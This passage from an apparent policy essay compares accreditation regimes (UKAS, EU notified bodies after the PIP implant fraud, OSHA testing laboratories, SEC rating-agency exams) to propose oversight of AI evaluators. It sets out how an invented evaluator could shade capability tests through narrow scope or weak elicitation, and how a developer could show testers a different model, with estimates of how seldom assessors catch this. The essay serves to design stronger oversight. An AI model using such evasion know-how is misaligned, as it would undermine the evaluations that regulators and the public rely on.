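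UKAS will not say publicly why it suspended the BBA, only that it does not suspend anyone for minor administrative reasons. The BBA told customers that the suspension had nothing to do with its competence. At UKAS's request, it then clarified in *Temporary Suspension of UKAS Accreditation* (2026) that the suspension applied to all its accredited work. The BBA was still suspended on 26 October, a month before the nine-month limit.

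This looks like firmer enforcement than in 2017, and an unannounced visit about ownership is a sensible way to check independence. Builders who rely on BBA certificates still cannot tell whether UKAS found a problem with the BBA's new owners, its technical work or both. UKAS does give findings to regulators when they concern public safety. AI evaluators also change their structure, as Apollo Research did when it became a public benefit corporation. A regulator that relied on their accreditation would want at least as much information as UKAS gives regulators now.

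### The chance of catching Marlow

Grenfell shows what assessors can miss in a file, but they also have to open the right file. Suppose Marlow shades one of its 12 reports each year, making the client's model look safer than an honest effort would. Assessors visit every year and read three reports at random, so they have a 3 in 12, or 25%, chance of reading the shaded one. If they recognize shading half the time, the chance of catching Marlow in any one year is 12.5%. Over three years it is

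1 − (1 − 0.125)³ ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. Marlow could expect to continue for eight years, on average, before anyone caught it.

If the assessors visited only every two years, as ISO/IEC 17011 allows, and still read three reports per visit, their chance of catching Marlow within four years would fall from 41% to about 23%. Reading more reports helps, but how much depends on whether the assessors can recognize shading. The table gives the chance of catching Marlow at least once in three annual visits.

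| Chance of recognizing a shaded report | 3 of 12 reports read | 6 of 12 read | All 12 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 58% | 88% |
| 20% | 14% | 27% | 49% |
| 5% | 4% | 7% | 14% |

Assessors can catch more shading without reading more reports if they choose reports according to risk. If four of the 12 reports are for the client that pays 60% of Marlow's fees, and Marlow shades only for that client, the assessors should read three of those four. Their chance of catching the shading over three years then rises from 33% to 76%, again assuming they recognize it half the time. This works only if the assessors choose the reports themselves from a complete list.

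An estimate of half is probably too optimistic. In 2017, the BBA's assessors had the right file and a strong reason for suspicion, and they still missed the gap in the fire tests. That file contained evidence they could have found, but two kinds of shading at Marlow might leave none.

One is a narrow scope. Marlow's suite has 200 tasks in 20 families, and the client's model would pass 80 tasks, or 40%. Suppose the client asks Marlow to leave out four families because they have little to do with its product, and the model would have passed 32 of the 40 tasks in those families. It then passes 48 of the remaining 160, and its score falls to 30%. The report accurately lists the tasks Marlow ran, but nobody has a record of the other 32 passes. An assessor would have little reason to object, because customers of laboratories normally choose what they want tested.

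The other is weak elicitation, such as stopping work on prompts after a week when a second week would have raised the score. A team that stopped early to please the client would leave the same records as one that ran out of time, so an assessor's chance of telling them apart might be closer to 5% than to 50%. At 5%, an assessor who read every report would have only a 14% chance of catching Marlow in three years.

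The consequences of getting caught might not deter Marlow much either. Without proof of intent, assessors would probably record a nonconformity for poor elicitation and set a deadline for improvement, which Marlow would weigh against losing $3.6 million a year in fees.

Assessors might do better by comparing the files for different clients. A well-run capability test logs every prompt and the computing budget for every run, so an assessor can measure how hard Marlow tried for each client. If Marlow spent ten days improving its prompts for each of the three smaller clients and four days for the largest, it should have to explain the difference. The reason could be innocent, such as late access to the model, and 12 reports a year are too few to rule out chance. Assessors would get stronger evidence by having another team repeat the test, as supervisors in some other fields do with an auditor's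 work.

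## The PIP breast implants and the reform of notified bodies

A second team can repeat Marlow's test only on the model the client supplies. If that model isn't the one on sale, both teams will be wrong in the same way. Something similar happened with breast implants. From October 2002 until March 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system throughout that period and found nothing wrong.

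Estimates of the number of women affected vary widely. In 2018, the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported about 30,000 in France, more than 18,000 of whom had had their implants removed, and tens of thousands abroad. It also reported that PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010, enough for up to half a million women at two each. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (2026) puts the worldwide number at "hundreds of thousands", which is more plausible given those sales. Some of these women received the approved gel, which PIP was still using at the start of that period.

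### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, a private organization that an EU state designates to assess products before they go on sale. According to the National Law Review, its work under the directive then in force included auditing PIP's quality system, examining the implants' design and following up after they went on sale. The directive also allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and run tests during those visits, but did not clearly require either.

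The details of the audits come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design of PIP's silicone implants and certified it in March 2004. The design file named a medical gel from the supplier Nusil, but PIP had by then been using another gel for more than a year.

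TÜV Rheinland made 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and never recorded a breach. PIP knew about audits in advance, and its employees hid the unapproved gel only when one was due. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from its purchasing database.

PIP did not, however, invent purchases of Nusil gel to cover the shortfall. Its recorded purchases of the gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department in their audits from November 2004 to February 2009, and they told criminal investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things to verify in a surveillance audit. The auditors could have noticed the discrepancy without opening an implant.

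On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health-products agency, AFSSAPS, visited PIP and found that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil's. TÜV Rheinland had made its last check two months earlier. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. The French health ministry later advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

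The inspectors may have had more reason to be suspicious. TÜV Rheinland's lawyers cited a report by the French authorities in which the rupture rate of PIP's implants stayed around 0.04%, about average for silicone implants, from 2002 to 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, patient complaints gave little warning during the first seven years of the fraud.

### TÜV Rheinland's defense

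In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. It describes a large and sophisticated fraud in which PIP gave auditors extensive false documentation and systematically concealed its use of a different gel. The company says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products. When the fraud came to light, it suspended the certificates and filed a criminal complaint. The criminal courts recognized TÜV Rheinland as a victim, and that finding became final in 2018. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

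AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) quotes the certifier calling the fraud "undetectable". In court, its lawyers argued more carefully that no notified body had to compare gel purchases with production without some sign of a problem. They said an auditor making that comparison would have had to pick out the orders for one Nusil product among many raw materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for old stock and canceled orders.

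This is a fair description of a full reconciliation, but a year with no purchases is much easier to spot. Leftover stock might have explained it, but the auditors could have checked by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered. The appeals court found that this one question would have confirmed the substitution. The French courts eventually treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud that had also been careless.

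### What duty the courts found

In the first French ruling, in 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. AP put the award at about $6.5 million. An appeals court cleared TÜV Rheinland in July 2015, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported, and about 1,700 women faced having to repay their compensation.

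In Germany, every court that had ruled on the claims had rejected them. One claimant, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She asked for €40,000 and argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming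 damages to national law.

The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP. In February 2020 the same court held in another case that patients can in principle claim damages from a notified body that breaches its duties, and sent that case back to a lower court.

In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland. As the court restated the duty in 2023, a notified body that sees signs of noncompliance must check the devices or the records of raw-material purchases, or visit without warning. Reuters described the court's 2018 view more broadly, as requiring TÜV Rheinland to check the implants.

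A second and much larger French case depended on whether there had been any such signs. In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found one in the "obvious discrepancy" between gel purchases and production. The court held that this discrepancy justified an unannounced visit, which would necessarily have exposed the other gel. It ordered the company to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

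The Cour de cassation upheld that finding of fault in May 2023 but quashed the damages and sent that question to a court in Lyon. The appeals court had blamed TÜV Rheinland for implants sold since April 2001, even though it had itself found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the Cour de cassation's most recent rulings, of 31 January and 5 June 2024, again accepted that the certifier could be liable where the facts called for an inspection that could have revealed the defect.

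French and German judges therefore applied the same EU rule but disagreed about whether there had been a warning sign. The French courts had the findings of a criminal investigation that had examined the purchasing records. The rule requires a notified body to look harder only after it has seen a warning sign, so a body that looks at very little will seldom have to do more.

### The fictitious hip and the first reforms

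In October 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph published an investigation that suggested the problems with notified bodies went beyond PIP. Their reporters posed as representatives of an invented Chinese manufacturer and offered notified bodies an all-metal hip implant, modeled on a real one that its maker had recalled in 2010. Some were willing to proceed with the product, and one told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

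There was no factory to audit, so the investigation tested how these bodies treated a prospective client and its paperwork, not how well they inspected. It also provides little evidence about the bodies the reporters did not approach. But a manufacturer needed only one lenient notified body anywhere in the EU to sell its product in every member state, and it could choose which one to pay.

The European Commission responded in September 2013 with two measures, one of which was a binding regulation on the supervision of notified bodies. Until then, each national authority had by itself assessed the bodies in its country. Under the regulation, experts from the Commission and other member states joined the authority for an on-site assessment before it designated a body. These joint assessments made it harder for an authority to be lenient with a local company whose certificates the rest of Europe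 had to accept.

The other measure was a recommendation that notified bodies visit every manufacturer without warning at least once every three years and test a sample of recent production. It also called for comparing the quantity of crucial raw materials with the quantity of finished products, the check that would have caught PIP. Notified bodies had no legal duty to follow the recommendation, though national authorities could ask why they hadn't.

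### The Medical Device Regulation

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021. The regulation turned most of the 2013 ideas into law. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again, including those that had been certifying devices for decades.

An applicant sends its national authority evidence about its staff, independence, procedures and finances. The authority and a joint assessment team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, each review the evidence and then visit the applicant together. The applicant must correct any failings before the authority decides whether to designate it, and a committee of all the member states gives its opinion on the draft decision. The designation lists the kinds of device the body may assess.

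After designating a body, the national authority must assess it every year. The authority also reviews a sample of the body's assessments of device files. This goes further than UKAS's checks on the BBA, which mostly concerned procedures.

The rules for visiting manufacturers are also stricter. Notified bodies must carry out a surveillance audit every year and an unannounced audit at least once every five years, which is less often than the 2013 recommendation advised. During unannounced audits, they must test samples from the production line or finished stock, and they can also take devices from the market. For the highest-risk devices, the surveillance audit includes tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the quantities of devices made. A lead auditor normally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

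PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so under these rules the company would have faced at least one unannounced audit in that time. Comparing quantities could have exposed the fraud sooner, even on an announced visit, because PIP never falsified its records of Nusil purchases. A more careful fraudster would have falsified them, so there is good reason to have both checks.

### Fewer notified bodies, and a queue

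The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the reforms. Only about 20 had passed the new assessment when the regulation took effect in 2021. By December 2025 there were 51, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which acknowledges that the low initial number created bottlenecks. Some of the bodies that disappeared were presumably those the reforms were meant to remove. Others may have been competent but unwilling to go through a long and expensive application.

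Existing devices needed new certificates too, and the queue grew so long that hospitals risked shortages. The EU postponed the deadlines more than once, and they now fall at the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that patients had gained from stronger safety requirements and oversight, but that the costs were disproportionate and fell particularly on small companies and makers of niche devices. Some devices had become harder to obtain.

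On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the rules for manufacturers. It estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year.

| Check | Directive in PIP's time | Regulation now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits of manufacturers | Allowed; necessary only when there was evidence of a problem | At least once every five years | Only "for-cause" |
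| Routine surveillance audits | Periodic | Every year, on site | Every two years if there are no safety issues; remote audits possible |
| Life of a certificate | Five years for PIP's design certificate | Up to five years | No general limit; periodic reviews instead |
| Joint teams' checks on notified bodies | None before 2013 | Before designation, and in a full reassessment every five years | Before designation, and at least every two years afterward; no full reassessment |

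The proposal would tighten the supervision of notified bodies but have them check manufacturers less often. MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's association, argues that notified bodies could then focus their scrutiny, including unannounced audits, on manufacturers with higher risks or a poor record. This argument has some merit, because auditing a reliable wheelchair maker leaves less time to audit a heart valve maker with a poor record.

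Notified bodies object in an open letter, which TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* describes. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, warns that authorities would often discover safety defects only after someone became suspicious or patients had been hurt. It also worries about the notified bodies' finances, so its motives are mixed. TÜV Rheinland argued nearly the opposite in the French courts, saying that a notified body need not make unannounced visits until it has a reason to.

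The PIP case is a strong argument for the objectors. A for-cause rule would come close to restoring the standard in Schmitt. If TÜV Rheinland was right that rupture rates looked normal until the end of 2009, patients' complaints would have triggered an unannounced audit only a few months before French inspectors found the gel. Risk-based visits could avoid this problem if notified bodies can choose some manufacturers at random or because of the danger their products pose, but "for-cause" seems to rule that out.

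The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate for targeted simplifications. Companies and business associations sent 61% of the 427 responses to its call for evidence. Five came from notified bodies and one from a consumer organization.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband complained the same day that the revision would mean fewer independent checks, and objected to exemptions from the EU's AI Act for medical devices. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so the current rules on unannounced audits continue to apply.

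### When the evaluator sees a different model

An AI evaluator is in TÜV Rheinland's position if a developer shows it a different model or configuration from the one customers use. This can happen without any intent to defraud, for example if the developer updates the model after the test or removes a slow safety filter because customers complain.

Suppose Marlow sends 200 dangerous requests to a client's model through an account the client set up, and the model answers two. After the release, Marlow sends the same requests through ordinary accounts bought under other names, and the model answers 30. A rise from 1% to 15% is far too large to be chance, so the client has to explain it, though the explanation may be innocent. This check is equivalent to testing an implant taken from a hospital shelf. Marlow would need the client's permission in advance, since developers' terms of use generally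 forbid such requests.

Marlow cannot buy access to a model that the developer uses only internally, but it could use the check that PIP would have failed. The developer's servers can record a digital fingerprint of the model files and the version of the safety filter used for each request. An auditor could compare the total number of requests in a month with the number that the tested version handled. If that version handled 60% of them, the auditor should ask what handled the rest.

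Developers could falsify these records too, so someone other than the developer should be able to take the fingerprints directly from the servers, without notice. Marlow's contract would have to allow these visits from the start, because a client with something to hide would probably not agree to them later, and without them Marlow might never find enough evidence to insist.

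## How OSHA recognizes product-testing laboratories

OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, expects every laboratory it approves to certify workplace equipment to have contracts that let the laboratory visit manufacturers' factories without notice. Manufacturers have a strong reason to sign these contracts, because OSHA's safety standards forbid employers to use certain products, such as fire extinguishers and power transformers, unless an approved laboratory has certified them.

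OSHA calls its approval "recognition" and the laboratories it approves "nationally recognized testing laboratories." Recognition is a kind of accreditation, but OSHA assesses the laboratories itself and the result has legal force.

### From two named laboratories to an open program

OSHA's early rules accepted electrical equipment approved by a nationally recognized laboratory "such as, but not limited to" Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. Other laboratories could qualify in theory, but OSHA gave them no way to show that they did. OSHA published a procedure for this in 1973 but never put it into effect. MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, applied in 1974 and waited. *Lenny and Goliath* (Compliance Engineering Magazine, 1995) tells MET's story, largely from the viewpoint of its founder, Leonard Frier. The Federal Trade Commission complained to OSHA twice in the 1970s, and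 in 1984 OSHA admitted that it had created a "duopoly".

MET sued OSHA in 1982. OSHA settled the next year, promising to delete the names UL and Factory Mutual from its rules and create a workable recognition procedure, but it missed its deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and a judge gave the agency 120 days to comply. The final rule, published in April 1988 (Federal Register, 1988), removed both names from 23 provisions and opened recognition to any laboratory that met four criteria. MET gained recognition in May 1989, 15 years after it first applied.

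UL and Factory Mutual kept an advantage because the rule recognized them for five years without any review. UL could immediately adopt a new test standard or open a laboratory in Hong Kong, while MET had to wait for OSHA's permission. Shortly before the five years ended, OSHA extended the exemption indefinitely. MET sued a third time, and in February 1995 the court ordered OSHA to finish reviewing UL and Factory Mutual.

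By then OSHA's lead auditor had found that several UL programs, including one that accepted test data from clients, seemed to go beyond what OSHA's interpretation of its own rules allowed. UL held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances, so OSHA could hardly shut it down. According to Compliance Engineering Magazine, OSHA wrote a new interpretation that allowed what UL was already doing.

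### The four criteria and the procedure

*Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (29 CFR 1910.7, eCFR) requires a laboratory to have the staff, equipment and written procedures to test each kind of product it certifies. After testing, the laboratory must inspect production at the factory and check in the field that manufacturers use its mark properly. It must be "completely independent" of the companies that make or sell the equipment and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. It must also produce objective reports and handle complaints fairly.

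A laboratory applies for recognition for particular test standards at particular sites, and OSHA publishes the result. For example, OSHA's *MET Laboratories, Inc* shows that MET may test elevator equipment and medical electrical equipment. A laboratory that is already recognized must apply again to expand. Intertek applied to add a site in Singapore, and the public had until March 2026 to comment, according to WorkTraining's *OSHA Announces Intertek's Application for NRTL Recognition Expansion to Include Singapore Site*.

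Under OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019), staff first check that the application is complete, then review the laboratory's procedures and the test standards it wants to use. Two or more of them normally visit the laboratory for two or three days. They get a full list of its projects beforehand and choose which files to read. The laboratory then has 90 days to correct each failing, explain its cause and prove that the correction works.

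If staff are satisfied, the head of OSHA publishes a preliminary finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public has at least 30 days to comment on a first application and 15 on a renewal or expansion. OSHA then publishes its final decision with reasons. Comments may be rare; one renewal in 2020 received none.

Recognition lasts five years. OSHA must visit at least every two years and can make unscheduled assessments. A laboratory that applies for renewal on time stays recognized until OSHA decides, however long that takes. For later renewals, it can simply certify that it still complies. An applicant must show that it deserves recognition, but if OSHA wants to revoke recognition and the laboratory asks for a hearing, OSHA must prove its case to an administrative law judge.

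OSHA charges laboratories in advance for staff time and travel, whether or not it approves their applications. Laboratories also can't switch to a more lenient body, as they can among America's competing private accreditation bodies.

### What "completely independent" has meant

From 1999, OSHA presumed that a laboratory was under pressure if it had a substantial relationship with a manufacturer or major user of the products it certified. OSHA's *Electrical Reliability Services, Inc. (ERS) (Formerly Electro-Test, Inc.)* (2007) lists the policy's examples, including ownership of more than 2% of the laboratory by such a company or its major owners, significant financing from the company, and a senior laboratory employee with a significant financial interest in the company. The laboratory could keep its recognition only by presenting "clear and convincing" evidence that the relationship created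 little or no pressure, or by accepting conditions that removed the pressure.

This policy would have been much stricter with Marlow, the invented AI evaluator, than ISO/IEC 17025 is. Marlow's senior engineer owns shares in its largest client. If the holding was significant, OSHA's policy would have required Marlow to prove that it did no harm, whereas the European guidance on ISO/IEC 17025 requires the assessor to have proof of harm. It is less clear how OSHA would have treated the 60% of Marlow's fees that come from that client. OSHA probably did not count ordinary testing fees as "financing", since recognized laboratories generally depend on them for income, but its list of relationships was not exhaustive.

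Electro-Test, a Californian laboratory, did not meet the 1999 policy. The manufacturer Emerson Electric bought it on 4 October 1995, two days before OSHA published its recognition of the laboratory, and OSHA learned of the sale only afterward. Electro-Test later promised not to knowingly certify Emerson's products. In May 2007 OSHA proposed to refuse renewal because Emerson still owned the whole laboratory and OSHA could not effectively monitor whether the laboratory kept its promise. OSHA stressed that it was making no finding about the laboratory's technical ability.

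Curtis-Straus, a laboratory in Massachusetts, had a more distant tie to a manufacturer. The testing company Bureau Veritas bought it in 2005. The investment firm Wendel controlled Bureau Veritas and owned part of Legrand, which makes electrical products. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) records the laboratory's arguments, including that nobody had reason to expect "a complex international conspiracy" against it. Wendel gradually sold its Legrand shares, but it held stakes in other manufacturers, including 98% of a maker of industrial bakery equipment, and could invest in more at any time. OSHA admitted that it had neither the staff nor the expertise to keep track of Wendel's investments.

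Curtis-Straus eventually offered to pay an outside contractor to watch for any link between its clients and Wendel. OSHA (2014) accepted this along with other conditions and renewed the recognition, nearly ten years after the laboratory had asked. OSHA found that Curtis-Straus was not free from commercial pressure, yet concluded that with these conditions it was "completely independent". The conditions also added another checker paid by the company it checks. But OSHA published the ownership percentages, the shared directors and its reasons, which is far more than UKAS has disclosed about its suspension of the BBA.

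The 2019 directive dropped this approach. OSHA now asks whether a laboratory can identify its risks to impartiality and eliminate or control them well enough to keep "the confidence of a reasonable person". A laboratory satisfies the regulation if it meets the applicable parts of ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065, plus OSHA's own additions. The words "completely independent" are still in the law, but in practice OSHA now mostly follows the international standards. Marlow's file of safeguards might now be enough.

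### Slow decisions and few revocations

*Product Safety Laboratories* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a drawback of the strict policy. GAO examined the 13 applications that OSHA had approved in the five years to June 2012 and found that none met OSHA's own targets.

| Application | Number approved | Time taken | OSHA's target |
|---|---|---|---|
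| First recognition | 2 | 2.6 and 5 years | 12–18 months |
| Wider scope | 10 | 1.2–3.2 years | 6–8 months |
| Renewal | 1 | 4.4 years | 3–4 months |

Another 29 applications were pending, 12 of them for longer than the five years that recognition lasts. Most of those were renewals, which OSHA was holding while it rewrote its policy on independence.

The program's four staff members assessed applicants, investigated complaints, answered other federal agencies and were supposed to audit about 120 sites around the world. To reduce the application backlog, OSHA moved a senior engineer from audits to applications, so existing laboratories got fewer visits and the program collected less in audit fees. OSHA expected to collect about $100,000 in 2012 and spend $870,000. The person who reviewed an application often made the final recommendation too, which ISO/IEC 17011 would not allow at an accreditation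 body.

Most of the delay came from waiting in a queue. OSHA estimated that a first application took about two and a half months of staff work. Three applicants whose files GAO read had spent 6 to 11 months on revisions, and public comment takes another month. Without a queue, recognition would therefore have taken roughly 10 to 15 months, but it took 31 months for one of the two laboratories that gained it and 60 months for the other.

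The Labor Department, which OSHA belongs to, agreed to review the program's structure. OSHA (2018) predicted that new fees and procedures would shorten processing times, and the 2019 directive simplified the requirements. There is little evidence yet of how much these changes helped. OSHA's *Bureau Veritas Consumer Products Services, Inc* (2021) concerns a laboratory, at Curtis-Straus's old address, that asked for renewal in May 2018 and received it in March 2021. The renewal took 33 months against a target of three or four, and 22 of those months passed before the pandemic began to disrupt government offices.

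The program has grown slowly. GAO counted 15 laboratories in 2012, and Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) reported 19. Japan's JET joined in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Japan’s JET Lab Joins OSHA’s Official Safety-Testing Club* (2025).

OSHA sometimes ends a laboratory's recognition. In February 2008, it revoked the recognition of Applied Research Laboratories after finding deficiencies in its testing and certification (ISHN, *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 2008). GAO found that OSHA formally refused to renew one laboratory's recognition between 2007 and 2012. GAO did not name the laboratory, though the dates fit Electro-Test. That decision took more than eight years, during which the laboratory could keep certifying products.

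The number of formal refusals understates how many applicants fail. Seven applications from those five years ended without a published decision, some presumably because the applicant expected a refusal. In at least one case, OSHA itself suggested withdrawing. Employers and other outsiders can look up what a laboratory may test but not how many faults OSHA found in its last audit, because OSHA's procedures have it give its audit report to the laboratory and do not require it to publish one.

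### Adapting the program to frontier AI

Frontier AI testing could use several of these features, above all the legal requirement for certification. If the law required a report from a recognized evaluator before release, Marlow would no longer depend on developers' invitations and could insist on adequate access. This requirement would have to bind the developer, though. OSHA's rule binds the employer who uses the equipment, which gives the manufacturer a reason to seek certification. A similar rule for AI customers would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

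The biggest obstacle is the lack of settled test standards. A recognized laboratory tests a product against a published standard that industry, users, experts and government helped write, and that is accepted nationally as providing an adequate level of safety. There is no comparable standard for AI capability tests, and nobody has agreed what score would be adequate. OSHA's regulation lets a laboratory propose a different standard, but OSHA must first decide that it provides enough safety, and AI evaluators can't yet judge that.

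An AI program could avoid that question at first by recognizing evaluators without certifying models. A developer would have to get its model tested by a recognized evaluator and publish the result, but the evaluator would not have to declare the model safe. The government could add danger limits later, for the few capabilities where it had good enough tests.

Recognizing laboratories test by test would also be too slow for methods that change every few months. Every expansion that GAO examined took OSHA at least 14 months. OSHA's own requirements can lag too. Its 2019 directive relies on the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, which ISO replaced in 2017. A modified program would need something like the flexible scope that accreditation bodies can grant, and the regulation has a small precedent for it. A laboratory may revise a test standard if it notifies OSHA, certifies that the new version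 is at least as effective, and sends the supporting data. OSHA can reject the change afterward.

Certified products also have to stay the same. A manufacturer agrees to build every unit to the specifications of the tested sample and to control the release of changed versions, and the laboratory inspects the factory to check that it does. An AI developer can alter a model's safeguards overnight, but the same contract terms would still be useful if the program defined which changes invalidate a report. New model weights or a weaker safety filter clearly should, and a new color scheme for the chat window clearly shouldn't. It is less clear whether giving the model a new tool should.

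OSHA could revoke Applied Research Laboratories' recognition because manufacturers had other laboratories to turn to. It could not have done the same to UL in 1995, because manufacturers had too few alternatives. An AI regulator would often face the same problem, since only a handful of evaluators can test for some dangers. Naming METR or Apollo Research in law would be quick, but it would repeat OSHA's original mistake by shutting out newcomers and making it hard for the regulator to hold the named evaluators to rules it wrote later. Giving every qualified applicant provisional recognition on the same terms would be better. The threat of revocation would also be more credible if a government institute could run the most important tests itself.

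An AI regulator would need either more than four people or outside help. The Federal Communications Commission has outside accreditation bodies assess the laboratories that test radio equipment, and their recommendations become final only if the commission agrees. An AI regulator, whether federal or in a state such as California, could leave technical assessments to accreditation bodies and keep decisions about independence for itself. Those decisions should rest on ties a small staff can check, such as shares held by employees and each client's portion of the evaluator's income, rather than on tracing an investor's holdings around the world, as in the Curtis-Straus case.

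OSHA's regulation does not limit how much of a laboratory's revenue may come from one manufacturer. This gap matters less when a laboratory can find other customers among thousands of companies. Marlow has four clients, so an AI program would need its own rule on income, such as a required one-year reserve.

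## How the SEC and ESMA examine credit rating agencies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids a credit rating agency to issue or maintain a rating requested by any client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in its last financial year. OSHA has no comparable rule. Marlow, which gets 60% of its revenue from its largest client, would be over the SEC's limit.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Like AI evaluators, they usually depend on the party they assess for their fees, while investors and regulators rely on the results without paying for them. There are also few agencies, and Carrier Management (2013) reported that S&P, Moody's and Fitch earned 94.7% of industry revenue. But an agency rates thousands of borrowers, and defaults eventually show whether its ratings were too generous. AI evaluators have few clients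 and no comparable record of outcomes.

### What examiners found in 2008

Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to many securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. When borrowers stopped paying, many of these securities lost most of their value. The SEC began registering agencies only in 2007, and it published the findings of its first major examination of the three largest in July 2008, too late to help investors who had already bought the securities.

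The SEC (2008) spent ten months on that examination. None of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities, although the deals had grown much more numerous and complex since 2002. The agencies didn't always record why they had departed from their models' results, or who had taken part in a decision. They also seemed to check existing ratings less thoroughly than new ones. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that firms without enough staff "often cut corners".

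The examiners also found that people who worked on ratings took part in fee discussions, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008). An analyst who takes part in those discussions knows how much revenue the agency could lose by giving a harsh rating. SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* adds that market share was among the conflicts the examiners reviewed.

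### Yearly examinations in the United States

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, passed in 2010. It required the SEC to set up an Office of Credit Ratings and to examine every registered agency at least once a year. Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, as the SEC (2025) reported. Examiners must cover eight areas:

- whether the agency follows its own policies and rating methods
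- conflicts of interest
- ethics policies
- internal supervisory controls
- governance
- the work of the compliance officer
- complaints
- rules on the later jobs of former staff

An agency must also have effective internal controls over how it follows its methods. Examiners test these controls by reading a sample of rating files. They choose the files partly by risk, which they judge from the size of a market, the agency's activity in it and the likely harm to investors if a rating didn't follow the agency's methods. They send the agency a letter with findings and recommendations, and later check whether it has acted on them. They can refer serious matters to the SEC's enforcement division. The SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration, entirely or for one class of ratings.

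The SEC publishes a summary of its examination findings every year. In 2013, one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and four smaller ones had not separated their analysts from their business staff, according to Carrier Management. In 2018, examiners again found agencies departing from their own criteria, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus*.

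In the examinations that ended in September 2024, the SEC found apparent breaches at eight of the ten agencies. At one large agency, an analyst had voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that many ratings needed changing, and the agency apparently called an unscheduled committee meeting as a result. Two agencies had kept no record of why a rating differed materially from the one their model implied. The SEC had found the same fault in 2008.

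There had still been some improvement. In 2008 the three largest agencies lacked comprehensive procedures for a class of securities, whereas most of the 2024 findings concern agencies that had a procedure and sometimes failed to follow it. Yearly examinations still miss problems, however. A medium-sized agency left out part of its required method when rating one borrower for about five years. SEC staff examined the agency every year, apparently without finding the error. The chair of a rating committee eventually noticed it, and the agency reported itself.

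Investors can't use the findings to avoid a careless agency, because the SEC replaces the agencies' names with labels such as "Large NRSRO #1", numbered in random order. When UKAS sanctions an organization, by contrast, it publishes the name but not the reason. A user of AI evaluations would want to know both which evaluator was at fault and what it did wrong.

### The 10% limit and Egan-Jones

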